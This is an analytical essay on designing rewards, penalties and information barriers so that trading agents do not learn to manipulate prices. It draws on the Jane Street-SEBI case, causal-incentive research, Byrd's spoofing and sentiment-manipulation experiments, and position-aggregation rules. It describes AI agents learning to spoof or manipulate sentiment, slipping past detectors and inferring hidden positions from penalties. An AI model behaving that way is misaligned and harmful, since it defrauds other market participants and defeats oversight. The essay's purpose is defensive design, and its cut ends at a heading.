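But a large bet against an index is legal. Data on the whole group show that Jane Street stood to gain from a fall. They don't show that its trades caused the fall or that the firm intended them to.

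### Jane Street's defence

Tiwari reported Jane Street's position in the Business Standard article *Jane Street files appeal in SAT, says Sebi probe 'biased, pre-determined'*. The firm calls its trades conventional index arbitrage, which exploits price differences between instruments. It says this adds liquidity and makes markets more efficient. It also cites an internal report by SEBI's surveillance department. According to the firm, the department examined its trading in separate periods, or "patches", and in over 90% of them couldn't establish that the firm had influenced the index or its constituents in a way that benefited its derivatives positions.

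This would be important evidence, but SEBI has withheld the full report, so the public has only Jane Street's account of it. And failing to establish influence is weaker than finding there was none, particularly when prices are moving for other reasons.

The surveillance department's review dates from December 2024. Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October* adds that the National Stock Exchange had done its own review a month earlier, and that both reviews reportedly recommended against further action. Jane Street says the exchange analysed nearly 16 months of trading and found no evidence that the firm had distorted prices to benefit its options. It accuses SEBI of then telling the exchange to replace its objective criteria with another method so that SEBI could allege manipulation.

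If Jane Street's account is right, the exchange and two teams inside SEBI reached different conclusions about the same firm. SEBI had asked the exchange to examine the group's trading, so a narrow scope is unlikely to explain the difference. They seem to have disagreed about price impact.

At a hearing in October 2026, Jane Street's counsel argued that bank shares had sometimes moved in the opposite direction to the firm's trades. SEBI's own figures contain examples. ICICI Bank shares fell on the morning of 17 January while Jane Street was buying them. SEBI describes a sharp decline in the index during the last 45 to 60 minutes of trading on 10 July, but its table lists Bank Nifty futures at 52,282.95 when Jane Street began selling them and 52,311.50 when it stopped.

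This weakens the simplest version of SEBI's account, in which the firm sold and the index dropped. It doesn't clear the firm, because manipulation requires only that the price end up lower than it would otherwise have been, and the index might have closed even higher without Jane Street's sales. To settle the point, SEBI would need to estimate how the index would have moved without those trades, and its sums of price differences don't provide that estimate.

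In *Jane Street to SAT* (2026), Business Standard reports that Jane Street's counsel also argued that SEBI never defined a "large" position after the caution letter, although an internal SEBI team had used a delta limit of ₹500 crore. The firm paused trading for a few weeks and resumed when no clarification came. SEBI later wrote rules for monitoring such positions. The group's short position on 17 January 2024 had reached nearly 80 times the internal team's limit by 11:47.

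SEBI alleges that the conduct continued after the letter. On 15 May 2025, another expiry day, Jane Street held a large option position that would gain if Nifty, a broader index, rose. In roughly the last two hours of trading, it bought about ₹7,400 crore of futures on Nifty and its constituents.

### The appeal

The order barred the four companies from the Indian market and required them to deposit ₹4,843 crore, SEBI's figure for their unlawful gains. Jane Street deposited the money in July 2025, and SEBI lifted the ban later that month.

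In September 2025 the firm appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal (SAT), which hears appeals against SEBI's decisions. The firm wants access to documents, including the surveillance report, SEBI's correspondence with the exchange, and order logs with details of the other parties to its trades. SEBI replied that it had to disclose only what it had relied on and that it had already handed over more than 10 gigabytes of data. It considers the other traders' identities irrelevant because it doesn't allege collusion.

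*SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents*, in The Telegraph India, reported that the tribunal had paused SEBI's own hearing of the firm. The pause delayed any final order. SEBI hadn't yet issued a show-cause notice, which sets out the charges a firm must answer. SEBI's counsel told the tribunal that the notice might cover a longer period and more conduct than the interim order, according to Tiwari (2025), in *Sebi refuses more data to US trading firm Jane Street*.

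The tribunal finished hearing oral arguments in October 2026. SEBI's counsel said that Jane Street had still not clearly explained its trades, and that the order would "probably be vacated" if the firm could satisfy SEBI that it hadn't manipulated the market, as Tiwari reported in *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*. On 21 October the tribunal reserved its decision, which concerns the documents, not whether Jane Street manipulated the index (Tiwari, 2026, *Jane Street appeal*). News reports up to early December 2026 contained neither a tribunal ruling nor a final SEBI order.

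## Whether the reward, the penalty or the agent should see the firm's positions

SEBI had to combine the positions of Jane Street's companies after the trading. A firm that runs its own agent knows its positions in advance and can supply them to the reward, the penalty, and the agent's inputs (the data the agent receives before each decision).

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what an agent has an incentive to observe from what it has an incentive to control. In the closing-price example, adding the contract to the reward gives the bank's agent an incentive to control the closing price. Adding the contract to the agent's inputs doesn't create that incentive, but if the agent already has it, the agent can use the contract to work out which way to push the price. Adding the contract to the penalty can cancel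 the incentive if the penalty is large enough.

The main combinations are:

| Holdings in the reward? | In the penalty? | In the agent's inputs? | In favour | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Needs no position data; the contract gives the agent no motive | Nothing detects a trade that benefits the contract by accident |
| No | Yes | No | No motive, and a check on accidents | The penalty can reveal the positions |
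| No | Yes | Yes | The agent can learn when its trades would benefit the firm's contracts, and avoid them | The agent has the information that manipulation needs |
| Yes | No | Yes | The agent can learn to hedge the whole firm | Training pays for manipulation and nothing charges for it |
| Yes | Yes | No | The agent answers for the firm's result without direct access to its positions | It hedges badly, and the reward reveals the positions anyway |
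| Yes | Yes | Yes | Good hedging, with a check | Everything depends on the size of the penalty |

The main disagreement is whether a firm needs its holdings in the penalty at all, if it leaves them out of the reward.

### Leaving the holdings out of the reward

If the bank rewards its agent only for profit on shares, the agent's reward for buying 20,000 shares near the close is −$2,000, so it does better by not trading.

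This is the strongest alternative to a firm-wide penalty. It removes the Michigan manipulator's motive instead of penalizing it, so the firm doesn't have to estimate $H$, decide how large a penalty is enough, or move position data between desks in real time.

Leaving those holdings out of the reward removes only the motive they create, though. The agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained had no such holdings, and it still learned to make money by moving the price. An agent also can't learn to hedge a contract that has no effect on its reward.

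### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a causal version of the idea that could solve the hedging problem. They call part of an agent's environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and an agent can easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. One of their examples is an asset's market price, since deliberately influencing it may be illegal.

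In the bank's case, a chain of causes runs from the agent's purchase to the closing price, from there to the contract's payout, and from the payout to the reward. An agent can have an incentive to control the price only if some chain of this kind connects its action to its reward through the price. A path-specific objective breaks the chain while keeping the contract in the reward. The designer chooses a default action, such as not trading, and values the contract at the price that would have followed from it:

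$$r = \text{profit on shares} + H\,(P_{\text{default}} - 50)$$

If the share would have closed at $50.00 without the agent, the contract adds nothing and the agent's reward for buying 20,000 shares is −$2,000, as before. Suppose the contract is instead a swap, so the bank pays when the share closes below $50. If bad news would have taken the price to $49 anyway, the contract takes $100,000 off the reward whatever the agent does. An agent also rewarded in training for steady results can then learn to short the shares, because a short position gains when the contract loses. The agent then learns to hedge the contract without learning to push the price in the contract's favour.

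The designer must decide how much of the agent's influence to remove. The main result in the paper cuts every path from the action to the delicate state. For a market price, that would make the agent's 20,000 shares appear to cost $50.00 each instead of $50.10, and the agent would learn to trade far too heavily. The general definition also lets the designer cut only the path through the contract. This keeps price impact in the agent's costs, but it does not remove the incentive for any profitable round trip in the shares themselves.

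The model of Tsaknaki and colleagues suggests a compromise. In that model, a round trip has the expected cash flow

$$-\sum_{t} f(v_t)\sum_{j>t} v_j \;-\; \kappa\sum_t v_t^2,$$

where $f(v_t)$ is the lasting price change caused by the trade at time $t$. The first term is the effect of each trade on the prices of later ones, and the second is the extra cost of trading fast. If the reward holds the market price on the path it would have taken without the agent, the first term disappears. Only a cost remains, so the best round trip is not to trade. An honest agent with a large order would still learn not to rush. It would, however, underestimate the cost of buying more, because its reward would omit the lasting rise in price.

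All of this requires estimating a price that never occurred. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating what would have happened under a trusted policy, using a rule for how the delicate state normally changes, or freezing that state at its current value. The estimate can't depend on anything the agent's action affects, or the incentive comes back. For example, a designer couldn't infer the default price of one bank's shares from the actual price of another's if the agent can move both.

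Experiments alone can't identify these effects beyond a single time step. The method suits training in simulation much better than training on live trades, because a simulator can replay the same day without the agent. In live trading, the designer is left with the same unanswered question SEBI faced with Bank Nifty, which is how the market would have moved without the trades.

### Choosing agents by the firm's total profit

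A firm can leave its holdings out of the reward but bring them back in through how it manages the agents. Suppose it trains twenty agents on share profits alone, then gives more capital to those whose trading coincides with the highest firm-wide profits. One agent buys 20,000 shares near the close on settlement days. It loses $2,000 each time, but the firm makes $18,000, so the agent rises in the ranking even if nobody intends to reward these trades.

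Random price moves would slow the process. If the price has a daily standard deviation of $1, the contract's value swings by about $100,000 a day for reasons unrelated to the agent. An average gain of $18,000 would reach two standard errors after about 120 settlement days, which is a long time in a real market but a short run in a simulator.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes the general problem. It calls an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if the incentive were absent, and says that a change in the training regime can reveal it. One such change is population-based training, which periodically replaces the worst learners with copies of the best. The paper found that this could lead to high levels of failure.

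The remedy is to calculate the selection score the same way as the reward. Farquhar and colleagues did this in a simulation of content recommendation, where the delicate state was the users' preferences. When the training procedure chose which systems to copy, it scored them as if the preferences had stayed at their starting values or had changed as they would under a baseline. This slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time.

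For a trading firm, that means ranking agents by share profit alone, or valuing the contracts at default prices. The rule would have to cover every decision that affects which agents survive, including capital limits, retraining and managers' manual changes to settings. This would be demanding for a business that depends on its total profit. A firm might instead rotate agents between desks, so that no agent stays long enough to benefit from its own influence. In the recommendation experiment, a similar method of swapping environments reduced the drift at first but eventually increased it.

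### Harm without a motive

Even random recommendations caused some drift in that experiment, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if unmotivated actions are unlikely to harm it, and they say that removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the state is stable. Market prices fit this condition poorly, since every large purchase moves them.

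Suppose a client asks the bank to buy 100,000 shares by the close while the bank's derivatives desk holds the contract. The agent gets no reward from the contract, but its purchases still raise the price by $1 and the bank collects $100,000. A penalty or check that includes the contract would detect this before the close. The bank could then spread the purchase over a longer period with the client's consent, or reduce its own exposure first.

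A smaller experiment in the same paper shows another limit. An agent wants to reach an ice-cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. The reward is 10 for taking the short path and 1 for taking the long one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long one. But when the researchers made the second agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path on purpose. The researchers regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases. In a market, the equivalent agent wouldn't set out to push up a price, but it might sell into a spike that its own order had accidentally caused.

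So there is good reason to leave the holdings out of the reward, and also good reason to keep them in the penalty.

### Agents that hedge

An agent that manages the firm's risk needs some information about the firm's positions, but rewarding it for the performance of the whole portfolio can make manipulation more attractive. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trader who wants an account holding two futures contracts to reach a target level of growth. When one contract is hard to trade, the trader can place false orders to attract other participants and get closer to the target. In an illustration using S&P 500 and Nasdaq prices from early 1995, manipulation made more than honest trading or holding the contracts. The trader's list of possible actions already included manipulation, so the model doesn't show that an agent would discover it.

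It is safer for the derivatives desk to work out the hedge and send the agent an order, such as "sell 100,000 shares by the close". The agent then needs only a reward for carrying out the order cheaply. An order to sell as a hedge still suggests to the agent that the firm would otherwise lose if the price fell, but it doesn't reveal which contracts the firm holds, when they settle or how much exposure remains after the hedge.

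### What a hidden penalty reveals

If the penalty depends on the firm's positions, the agent can infer them even when they are left out of its inputs. Suppose the bank charges its agent exactly what the contract gains from each trade, and charges nothing when the contract loses. The agent buys 1,000 shares near the close, which raises the price by one cent, and pays a penalty of $1,000. It sells 1,000 shares on another day and pays nothing. From these two small orders, the agent can tell that the firm gains when the price rises. If it also has an estimate of $k$, it can work out that $H$ is 100,000.

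If the derivatives desk usually gains from higher prices, purchases near the close will attract more penalties than sales, and training will shift the agent towards selling even if it never reasons about contracts. Competitors who notice that the agent rarely buys near the close could then guess the firm's position. If the firm later retrains the agent on total profit, the retraining will start with an agent whose behaviour already depends on the direction of the firm's holdings.

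The firm could train the agent on made-up holdings whose sign is random and independent of the agent's inputs. The penalty would then be the same on average for purchases and sales, so the agent would learn to be careful in settlement windows without learning to favor buying or selling. Basing the penalty on the absolute size of $H$ would also hide the sign, but it would penalize trades that hurt the firm's contracts as well as trades that help them.

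Both methods have an important drawback. A firm-wide penalty is useful because it can treat firm A, which holds the contract, differently from firm B, which doesn't. But an agent that receives the same inputs in both situations will behave the same way in both, however long it trains. For its behaviour to depend on the firm's holdings, either the agent must receive some information about them or something outside the agent must intervene when it trades.

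### A separate system behind an information barrier

The second option is a separate position system, with an information barrier between it and the agent and its developers. During training, the position system scores the agent's trades using made-up holdings. In live trading, the agent sends each proposed order to the position system, which compares it with the firm's actual holdings and can then pass it on, reduce it, delay it or charge the desk's budget. The method of Farquhar and colleagues is compatible with this split because the designer can calculate the objective from information that the agent can't observe.

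The barrier will still leak. If the position system keeps reducing purchases but not sales, the agent's trading record reveals the sign of $H$. The firm can limit this in several ways:

- Stop the agent from learning after deployment, and remove the reduced orders from any data used to retrain it.
- Give the agent no running total of its charges, so that it can't use small orders as tests.
- Apply the same treatment to purchases and sales when the exposure is large, and accept that this will hinder some harmless trades.
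- Keep the detailed records on the position system's side, since a developer who reads a list of charges can reconstruct the holdings as easily as the agent can.

These measures also make the agent harder to improve, because developers can't easily correct a mistake if they don't know why the position system reduced an order. This drawback seems acceptable for an agent that only executes client orders. The firm may do better to give a hedging agent limited access to the positions and monitor it more closely.

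Separate systems don't settle whose positions the firm must combine, which depends partly on the legal rules for separately managed units.

### Byrd's spoofing experiment

Byrd's experiment has part of this structure on a small scale. A separate recogniser scores the agent's orders, and the score isn't among the agent's inputs.

The simulated market had one stock, 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 traders who compared the price with their own valuation, and 10 fast traders who predicted short-term price moves from the order book. The hand-coded spoofer bought shares, placed bids just below the best one, waited for the fast traders to raise the price, then sold its shares and cancelled the bids.

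To train the recogniser, Byrd cut the traders' activity into about 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions, of which about 3% came from the spoofer. A neural network that received only the type of each action (order or cancellation) and its direction (buy or sell), without prices or quantities, was very accurate. On sequences it hadn't trained on, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing.

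The learning agent used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. Its inputs were a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares or had open orders. It could buy immediately, place or update a bid below the market, sell, cancel or do nothing. Training lasted 10 simulated days and testing another 10.

Byrd tried two ways of using the recogniser's score $\Theta$, which runs from 0 to 1. Reward shaping multiplied the reward for closing a profitable position by $1-\Theta$, so an agent that the recogniser was certain about earned nothing from its profit. Action reranking added each possible next action to the agent's recent history, scored the result, and made high-scoring actions less likely. The average results per day were:

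| Agent | Agent's profit | Recogniser's score | Fast traders' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rules | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Fixed spoofing rules | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 |
| Learning agent that can't cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Learning agent without guidance | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learning agent with reward shaping | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Learning agent with action reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

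Both forms of guidance cut the score by at least 90% and left the agent with about a third of the profit. They also eliminated the unguided agent's rare but very large losses. The one-third figure is relative to the $61,764 that the unguided agent made when it placed bids for 2,500 shares. With bids for 1,500 shares it made $120,997, and the fraction would be smaller relative to that profit.

The last column raises a more serious doubt. The fast traders lost about fifty times as much to the guided agents as they did in the market with the honest rules, and the guided agents made about forty times as much profit as the honest rules. Byrd defines spoofing as a high score from the recogniser, so a low score counts as success. The guided agents may have found a legitimate strategy that the honest rules lacked, or they may have found ways to mislead the fast traders that were absent from the recogniser's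 training data, which came from a single hand-coded spoofer. Distinguishing these explanations would require a second measure of manipulation. Byrd acknowledges that guidance can inhibit only what the recogniser detects, and recommends combining several detectors.

The experiment also doesn't test manipulation that pays through other holdings, and the formulas wouldn't work well for it because reward shaping reduces only profits. The bank's agent loses $2,000 on its shares, so its reward would stay at −$2,000 even if a recogniser gave its purchases the maximum score, and the contract's $20,000 would not be reduced.

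Action reranking could make manipulation more likely when the manipulative action loses money, because it multiplies an action's estimated value by $1-\Theta$ before converting the values into probabilities. If an action has a value of −2 and the only alternative has a value of 0, the agent picks the losing action about 12% of the time. If the losing action gets the maximum score, $\Theta = 1$, its value also becomes 0 and its probability rises to 50%. A penalty for cross-market manipulation should therefore subtract an amount, as $\lambda m$ does, rather than scale down a value that may be negative.

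### Later experiments

More recent work has made evasion look like a more serious problem. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), which uses spoofing as a case study for a proposed oversight system, describes research in which a generative model learned to spoof a simulated market and disguise the spoofing as legitimate market making. A recogniser trained only on undisguised spoofing could miss such an agent.

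An agent may also manipulate the price without placing any unusual orders. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a trading agent a second output, a number from −1 to 1, that set the tone of social media posts written by a small language model. Another trader read the posts and traded on their sentiment. The learning agent's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value, and the agent was not told what the second output did.

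Across nine securities, the agent made on average 50% more when its posts reached the other trader than when it had no posts to influence that trader. The figure is rough because profits varied widely between runs and were lower with the posts for two of the nine securities. Byrd also measured these profits on the same periods the agent had trained on, so they don't show that the tactic would work on a new day.

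Byrd didn't test a penalty in this experiment and left guidance for the posts to future work. A recogniser like the one in the spoofing experiment takes only orders and cancellations as inputs, so it would have had no record of the posts.

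## Which accounts, entities and agents count as the firm

A position system needs a list of whose positions to add up. SEBI treated the four Jane Street companies as one group after they had traded, but a firm that polices its own agents needs the list before each order goes out. It can build the list in four steps: register its legal entities, accounts, desks and agents; link them by ownership and by control of trading decisions; decide how much of each client, fund and joint-venture position to count; and record the date of each link.

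### The register

Companies, desks and agents overlap, so an organisation chart is not enough to track them. A desk may trade through accounts in three companies, one company may have ten desks, and an agent may have access to accounts on several desks. Each account therefore needs a record of the company that owns it, the desks that use it and the agents that can send orders from it. Each agent needs a record of the trained model behind it, since one model may run under several names.

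If the register omits an account, the penalty doesn't cover anything in it. The most likely omissions are probably mundane, such as an account left over from testing or one that came with an acquired company. The register can also include accounts it shouldn't. If a broker counts its customers' accounts as its own, five hundred customers buying near the close will look like one large buyer, and the penalty will penalize the broker's agent for price moves the agent didn't cause.

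### Ownership and control

US futures rules offer a model for defining the firm. Federal position limits cap how much of certain commodity derivatives one trader may hold for speculation. To stop traders from evading a cap by splitting up their holdings, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission makes them combine accounts. According to *Position Limits*, guidance from the exchange operator CME Group, a person must combine all positions in accounts whose trading they control, directly or indirectly, or in which they own at least a 10% stake. People who trade under an agreement with each other also count as one trader.

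A 10% owner must count the whole account. This rule suits a limit on size but would distort a manipulation penalty. Suppose the bank owns 10% of a trading company whose contracts gain $100,000 for each dollar the share price rises. The bank's share of that gain is $10,000, so the stake adds 10,000 to its linked exposure $H$. Under the earlier profit formula, the bank could make at most $500 by moving the price to benefit this stake. Counting the full position would raise that figure to $50,000.

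The 10% threshold can also leave out too much. A 9% stake in a company with an exposure of 1,000,000 gives the bank an exposure of 90,000. That is enough for a manipulation profit of $40,500, but the stake fails the ownership test.

A penalty needs both the control test and the ownership test. The firm should use control to decide whose orders to add together, since anyone who directs two accounts can split a purchase between them, and ownership to decide whose gains to add together and in what proportion.

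It is harder to tell who controls an agent than who controls an account. The people who set an agent's reward, retrain it or change its limits affect its trades, so they belong in the control record even if they never place an order.

Ten copies of one model will send similar orders when they receive similar prices, even if they exchange no messages and have separate accounts and supervisors. The CFTC's 2016 aggregation rule has a provision that fits this case, which extended aggregation to "substantially identical" trading, according to Daly and Preiserowicz's *Recent CFTC Rule Changes That Affect Hedge Funds*. The provision currently has little practical force. *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No-Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that CFTC staff won't recommend enforcement over it unless a trader wilfully circumvents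 the limits. A firm designing a penalty has good reason to be stricter, because ten copies push up a price just as far when nobody meant to evade the limits.

### Independently controlled accounts

The CFTC exempts some accounts that would otherwise count together, including those that a bank, insurer or fund operator authorises an "independent account controller" to trade. As of August 2026, the definitions in eCFR's *Limits on Positions* require the controller to trade without the firm's day-to-day direction, independently of the firm and its other controllers, and without knowing those other controllers' trading decisions. The firm may keep only the minimum control it needs to fulfil its duties, including its duty to supervise the trading diligently.

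A similar exemption covers companies that a trader partly owns, but an owner can't qualify by deliberately staying ignorant of the company's trading. In a staff letter, the CFTC repeats its view that an owner "should be aware" of that trading if the owner can in effect control the company or routinely has access to the relevant information.

The aggregation rule requires firms to file a notice to use these exemptions. The staff relief lets them skip the notice unless the CFTC or an exchange asks for one, in which case they have five business days to file it. The relief lasts until a new rule takes effect. The CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026) states that firms do not submit the reports described in the aggregation rule, and it calls its own estimates of the paperwork "hypothetical". So the filings can't show how many firms rely on the exemptions or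 how they decide which accounts to aggregate.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has a comparable rule for short sales, in which the seller doesn't own the shares. Whether a sale counts as short depends on the seller's net position. Under the rule, which Deloitte's *Regulation SHO* reproduces, a broker-dealer must add up all its positions in a security unless it qualifies to count each "independent trading unit" separately. The conditions for doing so include having a written plan of organisation. GlobalCapital's *Requirements For Short Sales In Threshold Securities* describes the conditions as a way to keep the units independent and limit abuse by units that coordinate their strategies.

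A firm needs more than a written plan to make its units independent. Mayer Brown's *SEC Division of Enforcement Turns Attention to Aggregation Unit Compliance* (2020) describes an SEC order against a firm with two units in a business that sold clients swaps on securities. Mondaq's *Broker-Dealer Settles SEC Charges for Short Sale Order Marking Violations* explains that all the traders reported to one front-line supervisor, who had real-time access to both units' trades. The SEC concluded that the firm should have netted the two units' positions. The firm paid $5 million and agreed to merge the units.

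This case is a problem for firm-wide penalties because a system that collects the positions of two independent units could give its operators the same access as that supervisor had. An information barrier helps if the operators can't direct trading and the traders receive only a decision on each order. Even then, a controller whose orders shrink because of another unit's holdings isn't trading entirely independently. A firm that relies on either exemption should settle this with its lawyers before it connects the units' data.

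### Why position-limit boundaries may not suit manipulation

Position limits restrict how large a holding one decision-maker can control, so there is a decent argument for counting two managers separately if they really trade independently. The same owner still receives the profits of both, though. If an exempt subsidiary holds the closing-price contract, its independence makes it less likely that anyone planned the purchases near the close, but the group still collects the $20,000.

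The federal limits also leave out contracts that matter for manipulation. They cover derivatives linked to 25 core commodity futures, so they don't apply to bank shares. Even for those commodities, the definition of a covered contract excludes commodity index contracts and contracts that settle on a monthly average price, unless a trader uses them to wilfully evade the limits. Someone who holds a monthly-average contract still gains from pushing up the price on any day that enters the average.

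Under their section on scope, the position limit rules do not affect the provisions on actual or attempted manipulation. A firm can therefore comply with every position limit, use every exemption correctly and still break the law on manipulation.

The exemptions are therefore most useful to a penalty as a test of control, to decide whose orders to combine. The penalty should still count gains on exempt positions.

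### Clients, funds and joint ventures

When others share in a position, the firm can multiply its exposure by the fraction of each extra dollar that the firm keeps. Suppose the bank has the following interests in the share price:

| Holder of the contracts | Exposure | Bank's share of gains | Exposure counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank itself | 100,000 | 100% | 100,000 |
| Joint venture | 150,000 | 40% | 60,000 |
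| Fund that the bank manages | −100,000 | 20% performance fee | −20,000 |
| Brokerage client | 300,000 | None | 0 |
| Total | 450,000 | | 140,000 |

With an exposure of 140,000, the bank would earn $98,000 from its best manipulation. It would estimate $50,000 if it counted only its own contracts, and about $1 million if it counted everyone's contracts in full.

A boundary that is too wide can also make the penalty too small. If the bank adds the fund's position to its own in full, the two cancel out and the penalty is zero. But the bank would keep its whole gain from a higher price, while the fund's investors would bear most of the fund's loss. (The 20% is itself approximate, since a performance fee usually applies only once a fund has made up earlier losses.)

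A brokerage client's holdings count as zero in the firm's position, but the firm's agent could still move prices for the client's benefit, as DiPlacido did with electricity. If the agent is carrying out a client's orders and the firm knows the client's other holdings, the firm should check the orders against those holdings without netting them against its own.

A bank may have no right to see the trades of its joint ventures. Markets Media's *Aggrieved Over Aggregation* reports industry objections to a CFTC aggregation proposal on these grounds. Asset managers feared having to count the positions of companies in which they held only passive stakes and had no influence over trading. Other opponents said that a narrow exemption would force owners to coordinate trading with ventures that others managed independently. A penalty can work with less information, because the joint venture could report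 a single number, its exposure to a given price, without revealing its contracts or strategy.

### Contracts, loans and employees

Gains and influence can also pass between entities through links other than ownership. In 2015 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets, made a proposal under which traders in the organised markets would have listed their "connected entities" and briefly described each relationship. According to FERC (2016), these included entities with certain ownership, employment, debt or contractual ties to the trader, and the data was meant to help its staff screen for and investigate manipulation.

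FERC withdrew this proposal in 2016 and replaced it with a revised version as part of a broader proposed data-collection rule. In July 2019 it adopted the broader rule but, as FERC recounts in a later order, declined to adopt the connected-entity part. In February 2020 it declined again, citing the difficulties and burdens involved, and moved the record to a new docket for possible later use.

*Commissioner Richard Glick Statement* (Glick, 2020), a partial dissent by a FERC commissioner, objected that the majority had never explained why an unspecified burden outweighed the benefit to enforcement. Glick argued that a trade may seem benign until an investigator knows how the parties are related, and that outsiders sometimes can't discover the relationship without the parties' cooperation. FERC also had no mechanism for tracking repeat manipulators who moved from one company to another.

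The burden is a weaker objection when a firm collects data about itself, because it already has its contracts, loans and employment records, even if they are scattered across departments. The firm could still record too many links, since a bank has thousands of lenders, borrowers and suppliers, and most have nothing to do with its trading. It makes sense to record a link only if it passes on gains from a price move, as a profit-sharing agreement does, or gives someone influence over orders.

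### Dating the links

Ownership and control both change, so each link needs a start date and an end date. Suppose the bank agrees on 1 March to buy a fund manager and completes the purchase on 1 June. If the agreement fixed the price in March, any later rise in the value of the manager's own contracts benefits the bank, so the ownership link should start on 1 March. Control of the manager's trading may not pass until June. Starting both links in June would miss three months of gains, while starting both in March could make the bank responsible for orders it didn't direct.

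Agents also move between desks. If an agent transfers from the index desk to the options desk on a Tuesday, Monday's orders still belong to the index desk. A register that overwrites the old assignment would move the agent's whole history to the options desk, and a pattern of purchases near the close could disappear from the index desk's record. The register should also keep a retired agent's links, because if the firm retires an agent a week before a contract settles, the agent's earlier purchases may still affect the payout.

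### ISDAfix and the desk next door

An interest-rate swap exchanges fixed interest payments for floating ones, and ISDAfix was a daily benchmark for the fixed rate. A broker recorded the going rates at 11:00 New York time and sent them to a panel of banks. Each bank could accept them or submit its own. Most banks accepted them, so the recorded rates became the published benchmark almost every day.

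The CFTC's *In the Matter of The Goldman Sachs Group, Inc* (2016) found that Goldman Sachs traders had tried to manipulate the dollar benchmark between January 2007 and March 2012 by trading around 11:00 and by submitting false rates. Goldman settled without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was $120 million, according to the trade publication SRP.

The case centred on two neighbouring Goldman desks. The volatility desk held swaptions (options to enter into a swap), some of which settled in cash against ISDAfix. The swap desk traded swaps and was responsible for Goldman's ISDAfix submissions. One day in October 2007, Goldman stood to gain on a swaption if the ten-year rate came out low. A swap trader confirmed the direction with the volatility desk, wrote "I'll just make sure it's low", and bought ten-year US government bonds immediately before 11:00. Buying bonds pushes their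 yields down, and the yield was an input to the benchmark. A monitor covering only the swap desk would have recorded the bond purchase but not the swaption.

The CFTC also found that traders were sometimes willing to buy at higher prices or sell at lower prices than the market required, because they expected the gains on settlement to at least cover the losses. These trades are the losing trigger that Ledgerwood and Carpenter describe, and another desk held the target position, which stood to gain.

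The desks also passed exposure to each other through internal swaps. In September 2008, the volatility desk agreed to pay the swap desk the ten-year ISDAfix rate plus a small premium. Seconds before 11:00, a swap trader sold ten-year government bonds, which could push the rate up. A volatility trader later complained, "So you gamed the fix and then charged us on top of it?"

The firm should include both sides of every internal trade or neither, because including only one side can make the firm-wide total wrong. Suppose the bank's derivatives desk holds the closing-price contract, with an exposure of 100,000, and passes that exposure to the share desk through an internal trade. The derivatives desk then has 100,000 from the contract and −100,000 from the internal trade, and the share desk has 100,000, so the total is still 100,000. If the data omit the derivatives desk's side of the internal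 trade, the total doubles to 200,000. If they omit the share desk's side, the total falls to zero, and so does any penalty based on it.

### Three agents with harmless books

The Goldman traders talked to each other, but agents can produce the same result without communicating, especially if the firm selects them based on its total profit.

Suppose three of the bank's agents run on different desks. The contract agent bought the closing-price contract three weeks ago. Today, in the last minutes of trading, the index agent and the momentum agent each buy 10,000 shares. Their orders alternate, so both pay $50.10 on average. The share closes at $50.20 and drifts back to $50.00 overnight. Each buyer loses $1,000, an unremarkable amount, and neither exceeds the 10,000-share cap discussed earlier. The contract agent makes $20,000 without trading today, from a price move well within the normal daily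 range. After subtracting the buyers' losses, the firm makes $18,000.

Suppose the firm-level penalty is the $20,000 that the firm's own purchases added to the contract's payout. The firm then has to divide it among its agents, and a natural method is marginal contribution. The firm calculates the penalty with all the agents' orders, calculates it again without one agent's orders, and charges that agent the difference.

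| Agent | Result in its own book | Firm's penalty without its orders | Marginal charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index agent | −$1,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Momentum agent | −$1,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Contract agent | +$20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |

The charges add up to $40,000, twice the penalty, because the penalty multiplies purchases by exposure. Removing either all the purchases or the contract therefore eliminates the same $20,000.

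A standard remedy from game theory is the Shapley value, which averages an agent's marginal contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined. Under this method, the two buyers pay $5,000 each and the contract agent pays $10,000, which sums to the correct total, but these charges can be too small to deter the agents. If each agent's reward includes the firm's total profit, the index agent's purchase raises that profit by $8,500, from $9,500 to $18,000. The purchase therefore still adds $3,500 to the agent's reward after a $5,000 charge, whereas the full marginal charge of $10,000 would make it reduce the reward by $1,500.

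The full marginal charge is the firm's penalty minus what the penalty would be without the agent's orders. The agent's actions don't affect the second amount, so subtracting the charge from the agent's reward gives it the same incentive as subtracting the firm's whole penalty. The charges add up to more than the firm's penalty, which hardly matters in training because nobody pays them, but matters more if the firm takes them from the desks' budgets.

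### Where marginal contribution misleads

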